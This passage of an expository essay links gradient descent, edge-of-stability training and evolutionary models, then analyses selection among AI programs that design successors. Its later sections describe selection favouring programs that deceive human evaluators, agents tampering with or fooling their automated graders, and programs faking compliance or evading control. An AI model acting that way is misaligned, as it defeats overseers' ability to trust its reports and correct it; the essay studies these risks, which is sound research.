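All these rates describe infinitely small steps, but computers take finite ones. For the loss *w*²/2 at *w* = 2, the squared gradient predicts a fall of 4 times the step size:

| Step size | Predicted fall in loss | Actual fall in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 10 | −2.5 |

With a step size of 2.5, the weight jumps from 2 to −3 and the loss rises from 2 to 4.5, a factor of 2.25. The next step raises the loss by the same factor. The prediction fails because the slope changes during the step. Fisher's theorem leaves out a similar part of the change in mean fitness, which arises when selection alters the average effects of the genes.

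On a quadratic loss, each gradient step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − *η* × curvature. If the curvature is greater than 2/*η*, each step overshoots by more than the last and the loss grows without limit. This suggests that training should work only where the curvature stays below 2/*η*.

### Training at the edge of stability

Real networks don't stay below the threshold. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, describe what typically happens when gradient descent uses all the training data at every step. They track the sharpness, the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most. In one run, they trained an image classifier with a step size of 0.01, so the threshold was 200. The sharpness rose to the threshold in about 2,900 steps. The weights then began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction,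 and the loss went up.

On a quadratic loss, these swings would have grown without limit. Instead, the sharpness dropped below 200 and the swings died down. For the rest of the run, the sharpness stayed close to the threshold, while the loss rose and fell over short periods but declined in the long run. Researchers call this the edge of stability. Damian and others explained it in earlier work. The curvature varies with the weights, and swinging along the sharpest direction pushes the weights towards places where the curvature is lower.

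A squared gradient can't be negative, so the gradient-flow identity never predicts that the loss will rise. Cohen and colleagues derive a different equation, called the central flow, for the average path through the swings. The loss along this path falls steadily, and the observed loss is this value plus a contribution from the swings. They derived the equation by informal reasoning, but it accurately predicts the smoothed loss of several kinds of network. The central flow takes a different path from gradient flow, so following the ordinary gradient in tiny steps wouldn't reveal where the network ends up.

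*The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) shows the same behaviour in a three-layer network trained with a step size of 0.5, whose sharpness levels off near 4. *Product-Stability* (2026) proves that gradient descent can converge even while the sharpness stays very close to the threshold. A rising loss at the edge therefore doesn't necessarily mean that training is failing.

Gradient flow is much more accurate before training reaches the edge. In *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained three kinds of image classifier with ten optimisers, which were SGD and several versions of it with momentum. Step sizes ranged from one ten-millionth to 1, and every run lasted 200,000 steps with minibatches of 4,096 images. When they adjusted the step sizes for each optimiser's momentum, the curves of loss and sharpness overlapped almost perfectly over a wide range. In this range, the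 choice of optimiser affected only how fast the network moved along practically the same path.

The match with gradient flow was best at the smallest step sizes, but there the loss hardly fell in 200,000 steps. The loss fell much further at intermediate step sizes, where the sharpness rose and gradient flow became less accurate as training approached the edge of stability. The identity is therefore most reliable when training is too slow to be of much use.

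### Noise, momentum and moving targets

With minibatches, each step follows an estimate of the gradient. Suppose the estimated slope for the loss *w*²/2 has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, and the step size is 0.1. At the minimum, the true gradient is zero and the identity predicts no change, but the next step moves the weight by about 0.1 in a random direction and raises the loss by 0.005 on average. If training continues, the average loss settles at about 0.026, where the noise raises the loss as much as the true gradient lowers it, on average.

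Variance in fitness drives selection, whereas variance in the estimated gradient slows the fall in loss. Frank notes, however, that noise can also help a network escape from a poor local minimum. Noise also makes progress harder to measure. At the minimum in this example, the squared gradient of a minibatch averages 1 even though the true squared gradient is zero.

*Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) explains that with minibatches, the sharpness of the loss on the full data need not settle near 2/*η*, even when training shows sudden jumps. It therefore discusses a measure of curvature along the direction of the minibatch updates. The central flow doesn't yet cover stochastic training, which Cohen and colleagues leave as an open problem.

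Momentum adds a fraction of the previous step to each new one. When steps are small, this only speeds up training, and Lee and Lee find that a fraction of 0.9 has the same effect as a step size ten times larger. When steps are larger, momentum can increase the loss. Suppose the weight has just reached the minimum at *w* = 0 and its last step was −0.5. The slope is zero, but momentum moves the weight by another −0.45, and the loss rises from 0 to 0.10. In Frank's terms, this change is all bias and no force. Momentum also moves the edge. On a quadratic loss, standard momentum with a fraction of 0.9 stays stable up to a sharpness of 3.8/*η* instead of 2/*η*.

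Finally, if the objective changes during training, the loss changes at a rate of −|∇*L*|² plus whatever the change in the objective contributes. Suppose the loss is half the squared distance between the weight and a target, the distance is 2, and the target moves away at a speed of 2. The loss stays at 2, because gradient flow lowers it at a rate of 4 and the moving target raises it at the same rate. The helper beetles posed a similar problem, because selection changed the conditions that determined their fitness. Grimmer gives the example of a bird species in which one generation hatches in a desert and another in a swamp, so the traits that help the birds survive keep changing.

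Changing objectives are common when AI systems learn from each other. If two equally strong chess engines train against each other and improve at the same rate, each may have a large squared gradient throughout training while still scoring half the points.

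## Models in which evolution becomes gradient descent

The imagined cloud of networks had no mutations, so selection gradually used up its variance and progress slowed. Several models include mutation, and under certain conditions they become gradient descent. Those conditions determine which results about evolution also apply to training.

### A parent and its mutant

The simplest model has a population of one. The individual's genome is a list of numbers, like the weights of a network, and a fixed function gives every genome a performance score. In each round, the individual produces an exact copy and a mutant, and one of the two becomes the next parent. The better the mutant performs relative to the copy, the more likely it is to be chosen.

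Suppose performance rises by 2 for each unit increase in one number in the genome, mutations are equally likely to change this number by +0.01 or −0.01, and the mutant's chance of winning is one half plus its advantage in performance. A mutant with a change of +0.01 wins 52% of the time and one with a change of −0.01 wins 48%, so the number rises by 0.0002 per round on average. If the slope doubles to 4, the chances become 54% and 46%, and the average rise doubles to 0.0004. With many numbers, the average step points along the gradient if mutations are equally likely in every direction.

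This result is not very surprising, because only the slope distinguishes one direction from another in the model when mutations are very small. Almost any rule that favours better mutants would therefore produce the same average direction.

The function must also stay fixed regardless of which rivals exist, and individuals must not exchange genes. A larger population behaves the same way if every mutation either spreads to all its members or dies out before the next one arises. The result also holds for many simultaneous mutations if individuals mix their genes so thoroughly that each mutation spreads or dies out according to its own effect, but the population then can't split into species. Real evolution meets these conditions only approximately. For example, if mutations favour some directions, the average step does too.

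Even under these conditions, the model gives noisy gradient descent, which is not the same as SGD. SGD's noise comes from sampling the training data. Suppose half of the training examples would raise two of a network's weights by the same amount, and the other half would lower both by that amount. The true gradient is zero for both weights, but SGD with one example per step always moves them up together or down together. Random mutations move them independently, so one often rises while the other falls. A result about SGD's noise would carry over only to a model whose noise has the same structure. Scoring each round's competitors in a different sample of environments would bring the two processes closer.

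### An acceptance rule from physics

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, also work with a single network. They mutate all its weights at once by independent, normally distributed amounts with variance *σ*². They keep any mutation that doesn't raise the loss, and keep one that raises it by Δ*L* with probability e^(−*β*Δ*L*). This is the Metropolis rule, which physicists use to simulate particles, and *β* is the inverse of a temperature. At low temperatures, they rarely keep a mutation that raises the loss.

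For small mutations, they prove that

average change in weights = −(*βσ*²/2) × ∇*L*

The learning rate is therefore *βσ*²/2, and each weight also receives random noise with variance *σ*². If the network rejects every harmful mutation, which corresponds to an infinite *β*, the result is different:

average change in weights = −(*σ*/√(2π)) × ∇*L*/|∇*L*|

Dividing by the length of the gradient makes the average step equally long on steep and gentle slopes, which changes the counterpart of Fisher's theorem. When every slope doubles, the average step lowers the loss four times as much with a finite *β*, as the squared gradient predicts, but only twice as much under the stricter rule. How fast a system improves for a given gradient therefore depends on how selection works.

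When *β* is finite, noise also keeps the network from settling at the minimum. In the long run, the probability of any set of weights is proportional to e^(−*βL*). For the loss *w*²/2, this gives an average loss of 1/(2*β*), or 0.0005 if *β* is 1,000. With a thousand such weights, the average total loss would be 0.5.

Whitelam and colleagues tested the correspondence by training networks to reproduce a sine wave. For a network with 90 weights under the stricter rule, the average of 1,000 runs followed gradient descent closely, although the largest weights differed somewhat. For a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 parameters, averaging 100 runs gave practically the same network as gradient descent. When they set *β* to 1,000, single runs looked little like gradient descent, but the average of 1,000 runs resembled it. Evolution no longer matched gradient descent when mutations were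 large, although networks could still learn with moderately large ones.

Averaging was necessary because most of each mutation is perpendicular to the gradient. A typical mutation of 7,489 parameters has a length of about 87*σ*, but under the stricter rule it moves the network only 0.4*σ* along the gradient on average. The proof shows that mutation and selection can follow a gradient without calculating it, but not that they do so efficiently.

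### The best of many mutations

*Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD* (Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic, 2023) starts from population genetics instead. The Gillespie–Orr model describes a population that was well adapted until its environment changed. Selection is so strong and mutations are so rare that each new mutation spreads through the population or vanishes before the next arises. The corresponding algorithms try random changes to a network, evaluate each one separately and keep the best.

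They prove that, for a smooth loss with a nonzero gradient, this best change converges on average to the SGD step for the same minibatch as the number of mutations grows without limit and the step size shrinks to zero. Because both procedures use the same minibatch, they share the noise from sampling the data, so this result avoids the objection to the parent-and-mutant model.

Evolution needs too many mutations to follow the gradient when there are many weights. A mutation in a random direction has a one in six chance of falling within 30 degrees of the gradient with two weights, one in 15 with three, and about one in 10^31 with a hundred.

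Kucharavy and colleagues hope that much less precision is enough, because SGD's steps vary so much. For minibatches of four images, the most common angle between two possible steps was 80 degrees. They then trained a network with 9,854 parameters to recognise handwritten digits, using only 20 mutations per step and settings copied from SGD. The network reached over 60% accuracy after 800 steps, compared with 10% for guessing.

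This shows that the algorithm learns, but not that it follows SGD. On a straight slope with 9,854 dimensions, the best of 20 random mutations lies at about 89 degrees to the gradient on average. It makes about 2% as much progress as a gradient step of the same length, and doubling that would take several thousand mutations per step. In the experiment, the angles between mutations that improved the network looked just like the angles between random ones, which agrees with this calculation.

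### Following a lineage

Grimmer finds both approaches too limited. In his view, a temperature taken from physics gives biologists no information about genetic drift, and Kucharavy's method produces only a simple form of SGD with the same constant learning rate in every direction. He derives a wider family of optimisers from a model he calls Darwinian Lineage Simulations.

The model describes a large asexual population as a cloud of points, one for each individual's genome. In every generation, selection multiplies the density at each point by its fitness. Mutation then blurs the cloud by adding a normally distributed change with variance *μ*² to every number in each genome. The environment can change between generations, but an individual's fitness can't depend on how common other types are. The cloud as a whole changes deterministically.

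Because the individuals don't interbreed or affect each other's fitness, one can divide the cloud into groups in any way, follow each group separately and put them back together later, as long as one multiplies each group's weight by its mean fitness in every generation. A group followed over time is a lineage.

Suppose a group is normally distributed, with variance *V*, and so narrow that the logarithm of fitness *F* is almost a straight slope across it. One generation then changes it as follows:

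new mean = old mean + *V* × ∇log *F*

new variance = *V* + *μ*²

Selection moves the group's mean by gradient ascent on log fitness, with the group's variance as the learning rate. If the group begins as a single individual, its variance is zero and selection can't move its mean in the first generation. With a mutation variance of 0.0001 and a log-fitness slope of 5, the mean moves by 0.0005 in the second generation and 0.001 in the third. The steps keep growing as mutations add variance.

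Eventually the group becomes too wide for the approximation. Grimmer therefore continues with only a part of it. A normal distribution with variance 0.0101 can be divided into smaller groups that each have variance 0.01 and whose means have variance 0.0001. Choosing one of these groups at random keeps the learning rate at 0.01 but shifts the mean by a random amount, which is the model's genetic drift. In general,

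variance of the drift = *μ*² − (new *V* − old *V*)

Grimmer calls this the noise relation. If the chosen groups have a variance of 0.009 instead, the drift has a variance of 0.0011. Keeping the whole group removes the drift and raises *V* to 0.0101. No choice can raise it further, so the learning rate can grow by at most *μ*² per generation.

Grimmer argues that this reconciles Fisher, who thought selection in large populations is practically deterministic, with Wright, who gave drift in small groups a major role. He imagines a maze in which fitness is constant along the corridors and drops to zero at the walls, with an exit to a region of higher fitness. Mutation spreads the population through the corridors until it reaches the exit, and its starting point and mutation rate determine when that happens. An individual lineage reaches the exit only by wandering at random. Both descriptions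 are correct, because the randomness is in which lineage one follows.

The equivalence relies on a population so large that every possible mutation occurs somewhere in it. In a finite population, chance can eliminate a lineage permanently, and Grimmer acknowledges that biologists usually understand drift as a real sampling error of this kind. When he calls an algorithm a faithful simulation of evolution, he means evolution in an idealised asexual population.

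### Which optimisers comply

An engineer can use the noise relation in reverse by choosing a learning rate for every step and then adding the drift the relation requires. Grimmer shows that SGD can satisfy the relation this way, as can a damped version of Newton's method, several approximations of Newton's method and the natural gradient, and RMSProp, which scales each weight's steps according to its past gradients. Each minibatch then corresponds to the environment of one generation, so the noise from sampling data is separate from genetic drift in the model.

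As engineers normally use them, none of these methods meet the conditions, because they lack the drift. The steps must also suit the curvature. After the first step, the learning rate can't depend on the current gradient, because a lineage's variance is already set when selection acts on it. RMSProp uses the current gradient, so Grimmer changes it to use only earlier ones.

When the drift is added, lowering the learning rate can raise the average loss. For the loss *w*²/2 and a mutation variance of 0.0001, a lineage with a constant learning rate of 0.01 ends up with an average loss of about 0.0025. Lowering the rate to 0.0001 raises this to about 0.25, because selection becomes weaker while the drift stays the same. In ordinary SGD, a lower learning rate also shrinks the noise, so the average loss falls.

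Adam requires a larger change, because its momentum can move the weights even where the current gradient is zero. In Grimmer's model, only drift can do that, since selection needs a difference in fitness. He therefore stretches the lineage's variance in the direction of past gradients instead of adding them to the step, so past gradients can amplify current selection but can't replace it.

Suppose a model has two weights with the same scaling, and momentum counts for 90% of each step. Past gradients of log fitness averaged 1 for the first weight and 0 for the second. If the current gradient is 0 for the first weight and 1 for the second, Adam moves them by 0.9 and 0.1, while Grimmer's version moves them by 0 and 0.1. If the current gradient is −1 for the first weight and 0 for the second, Adam still moves the first weight by +0.8, while Grimmer's version moves it by −1. With only one weight,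 Grimmer's version has no momentum.

Grimmer's only experiment uses the Rosenbrock function, a standard test function with two variables, arranged here as a narrow, curved ridge leading up to a peak. Ordinary gradient ascent with drift needed a variance of about 3 in a million to stay within the model's limits. Mutations, with a variance of 100 in a million, overwhelmed it, and it wandered at random. Adam and the altered Adam both solved the problem. This shows that the alteration doesn't disable Adam, but a test with two variables gives little evidence of how it would perform on a neural network.

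A procedure can satisfy the noise relation without being a good optimiser. Grimmer points out that one could follow a single individual, then one of its children, and so on down the generations. The variance would always be zero, and the lineage would be a random walk that fully satisfies the relation. Selection would then act only between lineages, when one weights them by fitness. How fast a lineage climbs therefore depends partly on how someone chose to divide the population, so it can't measure how strongly the population as a whole optimises.

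### Where the variance comes from

Selection and mutation determine the variance *V* of the whole population. Suppose log fitness is −*w*²/2, which has a curvature of magnitude 1. When *V* is small, selection reduces it by about *V*² in each generation and mutation increases it by *μ*², so the two balance when *V* equals *μ*. With a mutation variance *μ*² of 0.0001, the population settles at a variance of 0.01, and its mean moves like gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01.

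If the curvature is 100 times greater, selection removes variance 100 times as fast and the balance falls to 0.001. The learning rate thus adapts to the landscape automatically. Doubling the learning rate on the same landscape would require four times the mutation variance, whereas an engineer can set it directly.

| Process | Source of variation | What sets the learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | None needed | The engineer |
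| Metropolis rule | New mutations at every step | Mutation size and *β* |
| Best of many mutations | New mutations at every step | Mutation size and number |
| A lineage in Grimmer's model | Accumulated mutations | How narrow a group one follows |
| The whole population | Accumulated mutations | Balance of mutation and selection |

In the second and third rows, a computer generates fresh mutations of a fixed size at every step, so selection can't exhaust them. These models reproduce gradient descent with a steady learning rate partly because they leave out the supply of variation that selection uses up.

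### Recovery after a collapse

Other rules appear when selection acts on existing variation and new mutations hardly matter. Lin, Granek and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Selection in the Wake of Catastrophe*, study populations in which a disaster has left many competing variants. They use the replicator equation and show that, after an initial period, the gap between the mean growth rate and the best available one shrinks as

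gap = *n*/(*Qt*)

Here *t* is time and *n* is the number of traits that affect growth near the optimum. *Q* describes the shape of the peak. It is usually 2 if the best value of each trait lies inside the population's range and 1 if it lies at the edge. If *n*/*Q* is 2, the gap is 0.02 at time 100, 0.01 at time 200 and 0.005 at time 400. Gradient descent with a constant learning rate on a quadratic loss would halve the gap at regular intervals.

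Lin and colleagues checked the law against two existing datasets on *E. coli* exposed to antibiotics, one with 4,464 variants and the other with 261,332. Both datasets fitted an *n*/*Q* of 2, which Lin and colleagues interpret as two relevant traits. They calculated the recovery curves from the measured fitness of each variant instead of following a recovering population, so the law still needs a direct test.

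They also conclude that the mean traits follow the Levenberg–Marquardt algorithm instead of gradient ascent. This algorithm adds a damping term to the curvature in Newton's method. One can see how such a rule arises for a single trait, if the population starts out normally distributed with variance *V*₀ on a quadratic peak:

total movement of the mean = slope at the start / (curvature + 1/(*V*₀*t*))

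Early on, the damping term 1/(*V*₀*t*) is large and the mean moves in proportion to the slope. Later the damping fades, and the total movement approaches the single Newton step that leads to the peak. The formula reproduces the slowing progress of the imagined cloud of networks. At any moment, the mean still moves by the slope multiplied by the current variance, but that variance shrinks during the recovery, and the Levenberg–Marquardt rule describes the recovery as a whole.

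Vanchurin (2026), in *Geometric framework for biological evolution*, argues that biologists can't yet tell which learning algorithm evolution most resembles. He starts from the Lande equation, which amounts to Frank's law for log fitness without the bias and the noise, and treats the inverse of the covariance matrix as a measure of distance between organisms. Which algorithm evolution resembles depends on how this measure relates to the random fluctuations in the slope of log fitness. It resembles SGD if the measure doesn't depend on the fluctuations, the natural gradient if the measure is proportional to their covariance, and something like Adam if the measure follows the square root of that covariance.

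According to Vanchurin, no one has measured these fluctuations directly. His geometric reading also assumes that populations spread equally in all directions under the right measure of distance, which makes the link between covariance and distance close to a definition. Mutation-selection balance gives a variance proportional to one over the square root of the curvature. This would match the Adam-like case if the covariance of the fluctuations were proportional to the curvature, but that proportionality is still a guess.

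### Sharing theorems without sharing a unit

When two processes follow the same equation, a theorem about one also holds for the other wherever its conditions are met. A looser analogy can still suggest hypotheses. Biologists associate flat fitness peaks with tolerance to mutations, so Kucharavy and colleagues predicted that networks in flat minima would be robust to damage but no better at handling new data. They trained three kinds of network on eight of the ten digits. The kind with the flattest minima was the most robust to corrupted images but was no better at recognising the two digits left out of training. This is weak support for the prediction, however, because only this kind was trained with parts of its input randomly switched off, which could itself explain the robustness.

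No theorem of this sort can convert a network's loss into fitness. Grimmer's model treats the loss as minus the logarithm of fitness, so a type whose loss is lower by 1 leaves 2.7 times as many offspring. If an engineer multiplies the loss by 10 and divides the learning rate by 10, gradient descent takes the same steps, but the better type now leaves about 22,000 times as many offspring. Biologists could measure the right ratio for beetles by counting their young, but for a network both ratios describe the same training run equally well.

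In Whitelam's model, *β* sets how strongly a change in loss affects survival. Its value depends on the objective's unit, as does the rationality parameter that MacDermott and his colleagues fitted to the mouse. A chess engine and a repair agent could therefore obey the same equation with values of *β* that their programmers chose independently, and their losses would still have no common unit.

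## Selection among AI systems that design their successors

A network's loss doesn't determine how many offspring it has, but some AI systems write new programs, which are their offspring in a fairly literal sense. Suppose a company decides how much computing power each new program gets. The fitness of the program that wrote them is then the amount of computing power they receive, which can be counted much as a biologist counts young beetles. Harris works out how selection acts on such programs in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, published in April 2026.

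### A tree of designs

Harris places all possible programs on an infinite tree. The first program is the root, and the branches from each program lead to the successors it might design. No path returns to an earlier program, whereas in biology a later mutation can roughly undo an earlier one. The current programs determine which designs come next, unlike biological mutations, which are random. People determine the fitness of each design.

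If program *n* has fitness *f*ₙ, runs on *y*ₙ units of computing and designs successor *m* with probability *Q*ₘₙ, then in the next generation

computing for *m* = Σ *Q*ₘₙ × *f*ₙ × *y*ₙ

For example, a program with 10 units of computing and a fitness of 3 passes on 30 units to its successors. If it designs one successor with a probability of 80% and another with a probability of 20%, they get 24 and 6 units. In every generation, total computing is multiplied by the population's mean fitness. If hardware is limited, one can track each program's share of the total instead.

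Fisher's theorem assumes that offspring inherit their parents' fitness. Here every offspring may be a new design, so the transmission term in the Price equation can be much larger than the selection term. Suppose programs A and B each start with one unit of computing. A has a fitness of 4, but all its descendants have a fitness of 1. B and all its descendants have a fitness of 2.

| Generation | Computing for A's line | Computing for B's line | Mean fitness |
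|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 1.67 |
| 10 | 4 | 1,024 | 2.00 |

At the start, the variance in fitness is 1 and the mean is 3, so Fisher's theorem predicts that mean fitness will rise by 0.33. The selection term matches this prediction, but the transmission term is −2, because two thirds of the next generation descend from A and have lost 3 points of fitness. A's line is ahead after one generation but has less than 0.4% of the computing after ten.

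Fitness can fall toward zero without any selection. If each program designs a single successor with half its own fitness, fitness falls from 1 to 1/2, 1/4 and so on. Fisher's theorem predicts no change, because fitness never varies within a generation.

### The lineage exponent

To predict which line will win, Harris looks at how fast a program's whole lineage grows. A lineage consists of a program and all its descendants. If it starts with one unit of computing and has *Z*(*s*) units after *s* generations, then

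lineage exponent = limit of *Z*(*s*)^(1/*s*) as *s* grows

A's lineage has 4 units in every later generation, so this quantity is 1.15 after 10 generations, 1.01 after 100, and 1 in the limit. B's lineage doubles each generation, so its exponent is 2. In general, the exponent is the long-run geometric mean of the lineage's mean fitness.

Suppose a population has two lineages with exponents of 2 and 1.9. Apart from temporary fluctuations, the first grows about 5% more per generation, so it can make up a thousandfold disadvantage in about 135 generations. Its share then approaches 100%. Present fitness has no such lasting influence because it is only one factor in a product that keeps getting longer. When exponents are equal, they don't determine the outcome. For example, a lineage whose fitness is always 1 and another whose fitness is 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on both have an exponent of 1, but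 the second lineage's share shrinks to zero.

A descendant's exponent can't be higher than its ancestor's, because the descendant's lineage is part of the ancestor's. Harris illustrates this with a tree in which every program is equally likely to design a better successor or a worse one. The root has a fitness of 1, and fitness rises or falls by 1/2 in the first generation, 1/4 in the second, and so on. The root and its better successor, which has a fitness of 1.5, both have an exponent of 2. If that successor then designs a worse program, the new program has a fitness of 1.25 and an exponent of only 1.5, because later improvements are too small to make up for the loss. Only programs that descend from an unbroken series of improvements keep an exponent of 2. All other lineages eventually shrink to a negligible share of the population, although no program ever reaches a fitness of 2.

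Some lineages have no exponent because the geometric mean of their fitness never converges. This happens, for example, when fitness alternates between 1 and 2 and each period lasts much longer than all the earlier ones combined. For such cases, Harris uses an upper and a lower exponent. A group of lineages is sure to take over if its lower exponent exceeds the upper exponent of the rest.

Present fitness can also be a poor guide to which population will win when nothing is redesigned. In *survival of the flattest*, a population on a broad fitness peak outcompetes one on a higher but narrower peak because mutations do it less harm. Suppose fitness depends on two traits and mutations change each with a variance of 0.01. Harris's formula then gives a growth factor of 0.90 per generation for a population on a peak of height 1 and width 1 (the standard deviation of the bell curve), and 0.85 for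 one on a peak of height 1.4 and width 0.2.

Chance can have a similar effect. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) studies lineages whose members all face the same unpredictable environment. In each generation, one of two actions succeeds. Suppose the first succeeds 75% of the time, and individuals leave two offspring if they choose the successful action and none otherwise. A lineage that always takes the first action has the highest possible average, 1.5 offspring per individual, but it dies out the first time the other action succeeds. If three quarters of its members take the first action and the rest take the second, the average is only 1.25, but the lineage grows by about 14% per generation in the long run.

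### Benchmark scores and later generations

Experiments with self-modifying coding agents suggest that the difference between present performance and long-run promise matters in practice. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025) examined two earlier methods, SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine, which favour agents with high benchmark scores when choosing which to develop further. For each agent, they recorded the best score any of its descendants later achieved. The correlation between these scores and the ones the methods used to choose agents was only 0.27 to 0.44.

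Wang and colleagues' own method pools an agent's test results with those of its descendants. If an agent passes 6 of 10 tests and its descendants pass 8 of 30, its pooled score is 35%. If another agent passes only 4 of 10 but its descendants pass 18 of 30, it scores 55% and is more likely to be chosen. Wang and colleagues found correlations of 0.51 to 0.87 after removing the results most closely tied to the outcome they wanted to predict.

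The method also produced slightly better agents. Starting from an agent that solved 40% of 60 software problems, it found one that solved 56.7%, which is two more problems than the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent solved (53.3%) and four more than SICA's (50%). The pooled score estimates how good the best descendant will be within a limited budget, so it differs from a lineage exponent, which measures how fast the lineage will grow.

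Early results can also mislead. *Organon* (2026) describes a search that ranked each program by its own score or its best child's, whichever was higher. This rule kept a parent that scored 1.13 ahead of a candidate that scored 2.85, and led to the two worst results in the batch. The agent running the search then cut the weight given to descendants' success to 5%.

### Locked copies

Harris proves that a population's mean fitness converges to the highest reachable value if there is an upper limit to the fitness that programs can reach and the population satisfies a condition called *η-locking*. This condition requires at least a fixed share *η* of every program's offspring to be locked copies of it, which have the same fitness and can only produce further copies. Almost all the computing then goes to programs with fitness close to the highest reachable value.

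The proof compares two groups of programs. For example, if the highest reachable fitness is 2 and every program locks 10% of its offspring, one group could be all locked copies with a fitness above a threshold of 1.9, and the other would be every other program.

- The first group contains at least one line of copies that grows by a constant factor above 1.9.
- The second group can't grow by more than 1.9 per generation. Members with a fitness of 1.9 or less can't exceed that factor. Fitter members send at least 10% of their offspring to the first group, so they add at most 90% of 2, or 1.8, to their own.

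The first group therefore takes over. The same argument works for any threshold between 1.8 and 2, so the mean fitness must approach 2.

Locking reverses the result of the earlier contest between A and B. If A locks 10% of its offspring, the locked copies start with 0.4 units of computing and quadruple every generation. By the fourth generation they have 25.6 units, while B's line has 16. A's lineage exponent rises from 1 to 4, although A's own performance is unchanged. The exponent therefore depends on the rules for reproduction as well as on the program.

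A weaker condition, *η-preservation*, requires only that each program has a probability of at least *η* of designing a successor at least as fit as itself. It guarantees that the long-run geometric mean of fitness is at least *η* times the highest reachable fitness. If *η* is 10% and the highest reachable fitness is 2, this lower bound is only 0.2, and mean fitness may fluctuate forever.

Locking is also less effective if fitness has no upper limit. Suppose each new design is vastly fitter than all the earlier ones combined, and 10% of its offspring are locked, 1% are an even better design, and 89% are programs with zero fitness. Mean fitness then grows without limit, but in every late generation almost 89% of the computing power runs programs with zero fitness.

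### Usefulness and deception

High fitness benefits people only if people allocate computing to programs that are useful to them. Harris models this with the average utility to people of programs at each level of fitness. If this average is bounded and changes continuously with fitness, then under locking with bounded fitness, the population's expected utility converges to the average at the highest reachable fitness. That average may be low. For example, if usefulness peaks at a fitness of 1.5 and programs can reach 2, selection will carry the population past the most useful designs.

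If utility has no lower limit, the convergence can fail completely. Harris considers a case in which utility is the logarithm of fitness, so a program with zero fitness has a utility of minus infinity, which represents a catastrophe that a single bad program could cause. Even if locked copies come to use 99.9999% of the computing, expected utility is minus infinity if the remaining programs occasionally design a program with zero fitness.

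Deception can raise fitness without making a program more useful. In Harris's model, fitness is the sum of a contribution from genuine capability and one from deceiving human evaluators, and programs pass on the two traits independently. Suppose capability can contribute at most 3 and deception at most 2. A program can then reach the maximum fitness of 5 only by being as capable and as deceptive as possible. Under locking, mean fitness converges to 5, so both contributions converge to their maximums. A line of equally capable but honest programs has a fitness of 3, and after ten generations the fully deceptive line has grown about 165 times as much.

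This result relies heavily on the assumption that the traits are independent. If each point gained by deception reduced capability by two points, the most deceptive programs would be less fit than honest ones, and selection would work against them. Harris is right that selection favours deception when it is rewarded and doesn't reduce capability, but how much it reduces capability in practice is an empirical question.

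Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective tests instead of human judgement. Selection would then no longer specifically favour deceiving people, but programs might still exploit flaws in the tests. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which roughly 1,200 agents spent much of their activity trying to understand, fool or tamper with the automated system that graded them.

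A simulation in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) tested other remedies. No single remedy stopped deceptive beliefs from taking over without greatly reducing fitness. Only combining better evaluators with tests that adapted to the programs improved fitness, honesty and true value together.

### What the model leaves out

Harris describes the model as extremely simplified. Its programs don't communicate, form coalitions or respond to what people do, and they can't adjust their designs to the current state of the population. The tree also rules out merging two programs or reusing parts of an older one, which programmers do routinely. Harris doesn't know whether mean fitness can keep returning to low levels under locking when fitness is unbounded.

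People control reproduction in Harris's model, so it is a "breeder" scenario as Müller, Steels and Szathmáry use the term in *Evolvable AI*. In their "ecosystem" scenarios, selection arises from an open environment instead. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich doubt that AI development is Darwinian enough to support the usual argument that selection will make AI systems selfish. Harris's model avoids part of this objection because it doesn't assume blind variation, but it still assumes that reproductive success determines which programs spread.

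In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao cite Harris's model without criticising it and study how people and AI systems affect each other's growth, which the model leaves out. Programs with the same weights and infrastructure can all fail at once. If people then prefer to restore the ones that helped them, helping works like insurance, and selection can favour it even though it uses resources. The advantage disappears if people can't tell which programs helped, or if programs learn to restore themselves. Punishing unhelpful programs encourages genuine compliance only up to a point, because penalties that are too strong increase the benefit of faking compliance or evading control.

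### The exponent as a common scale

The lineage exponent has some of the properties a common scale needs. It has a true zero, it doesn't depend on how anyone writes down a system's utilities, and researchers could use it to rank a line of chess engines against a line of repair agents.

The exponents compare two systems only under one scheme for allocating computing. Suppose a company funds a line of engines according to the games they win and a line of agents according to the faults they repair, and the two lines have exponents of 1.2 and 1.1. If the company then doubles the funding per repair, the agents' exponent rises to 2.2, although they repair no more faults than before. The company's budget sets the exchange rate between wins and repairs, which the two systems' utilities could not provide.

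Like Crow's index, the exponent depends on the period over which one counts descendants. A line that doubles every week has a lower exponent than one that triples every month, but it grows much faster. Measuring growth per month corrects for this, but no finite record can determine the exponent. For example, a line that doubles for a thousand generations and then stops growing has an exponent of 1.

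Lo and Zhao's two-action model offers a way to remove the dependence on the amount of funding. They subtract a lineage's long-run log growth rate from the best possible rate in the same environment. The shortfall exactly equals the KL divergence between the actions' probabilities of success and the shares of the lineage that choose them, provided that unsuccessful individuals leave no offspring. For example, if half the lineage takes an action that succeeds 75% of the time, the shortfall is 0.19 bits per generation, whether success brings two offspring or two hundred. The shortfall still measures only how well a lineage propagates in one environment.

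How well a system propagates can also differ from how well it achieves its own objective. A chess engine that wins every game has a lineage exponent of zero if its owners stop funding successors. A program that persuades evaluators to fund its descendants can have a high exponent even if it fails every task they gave it.
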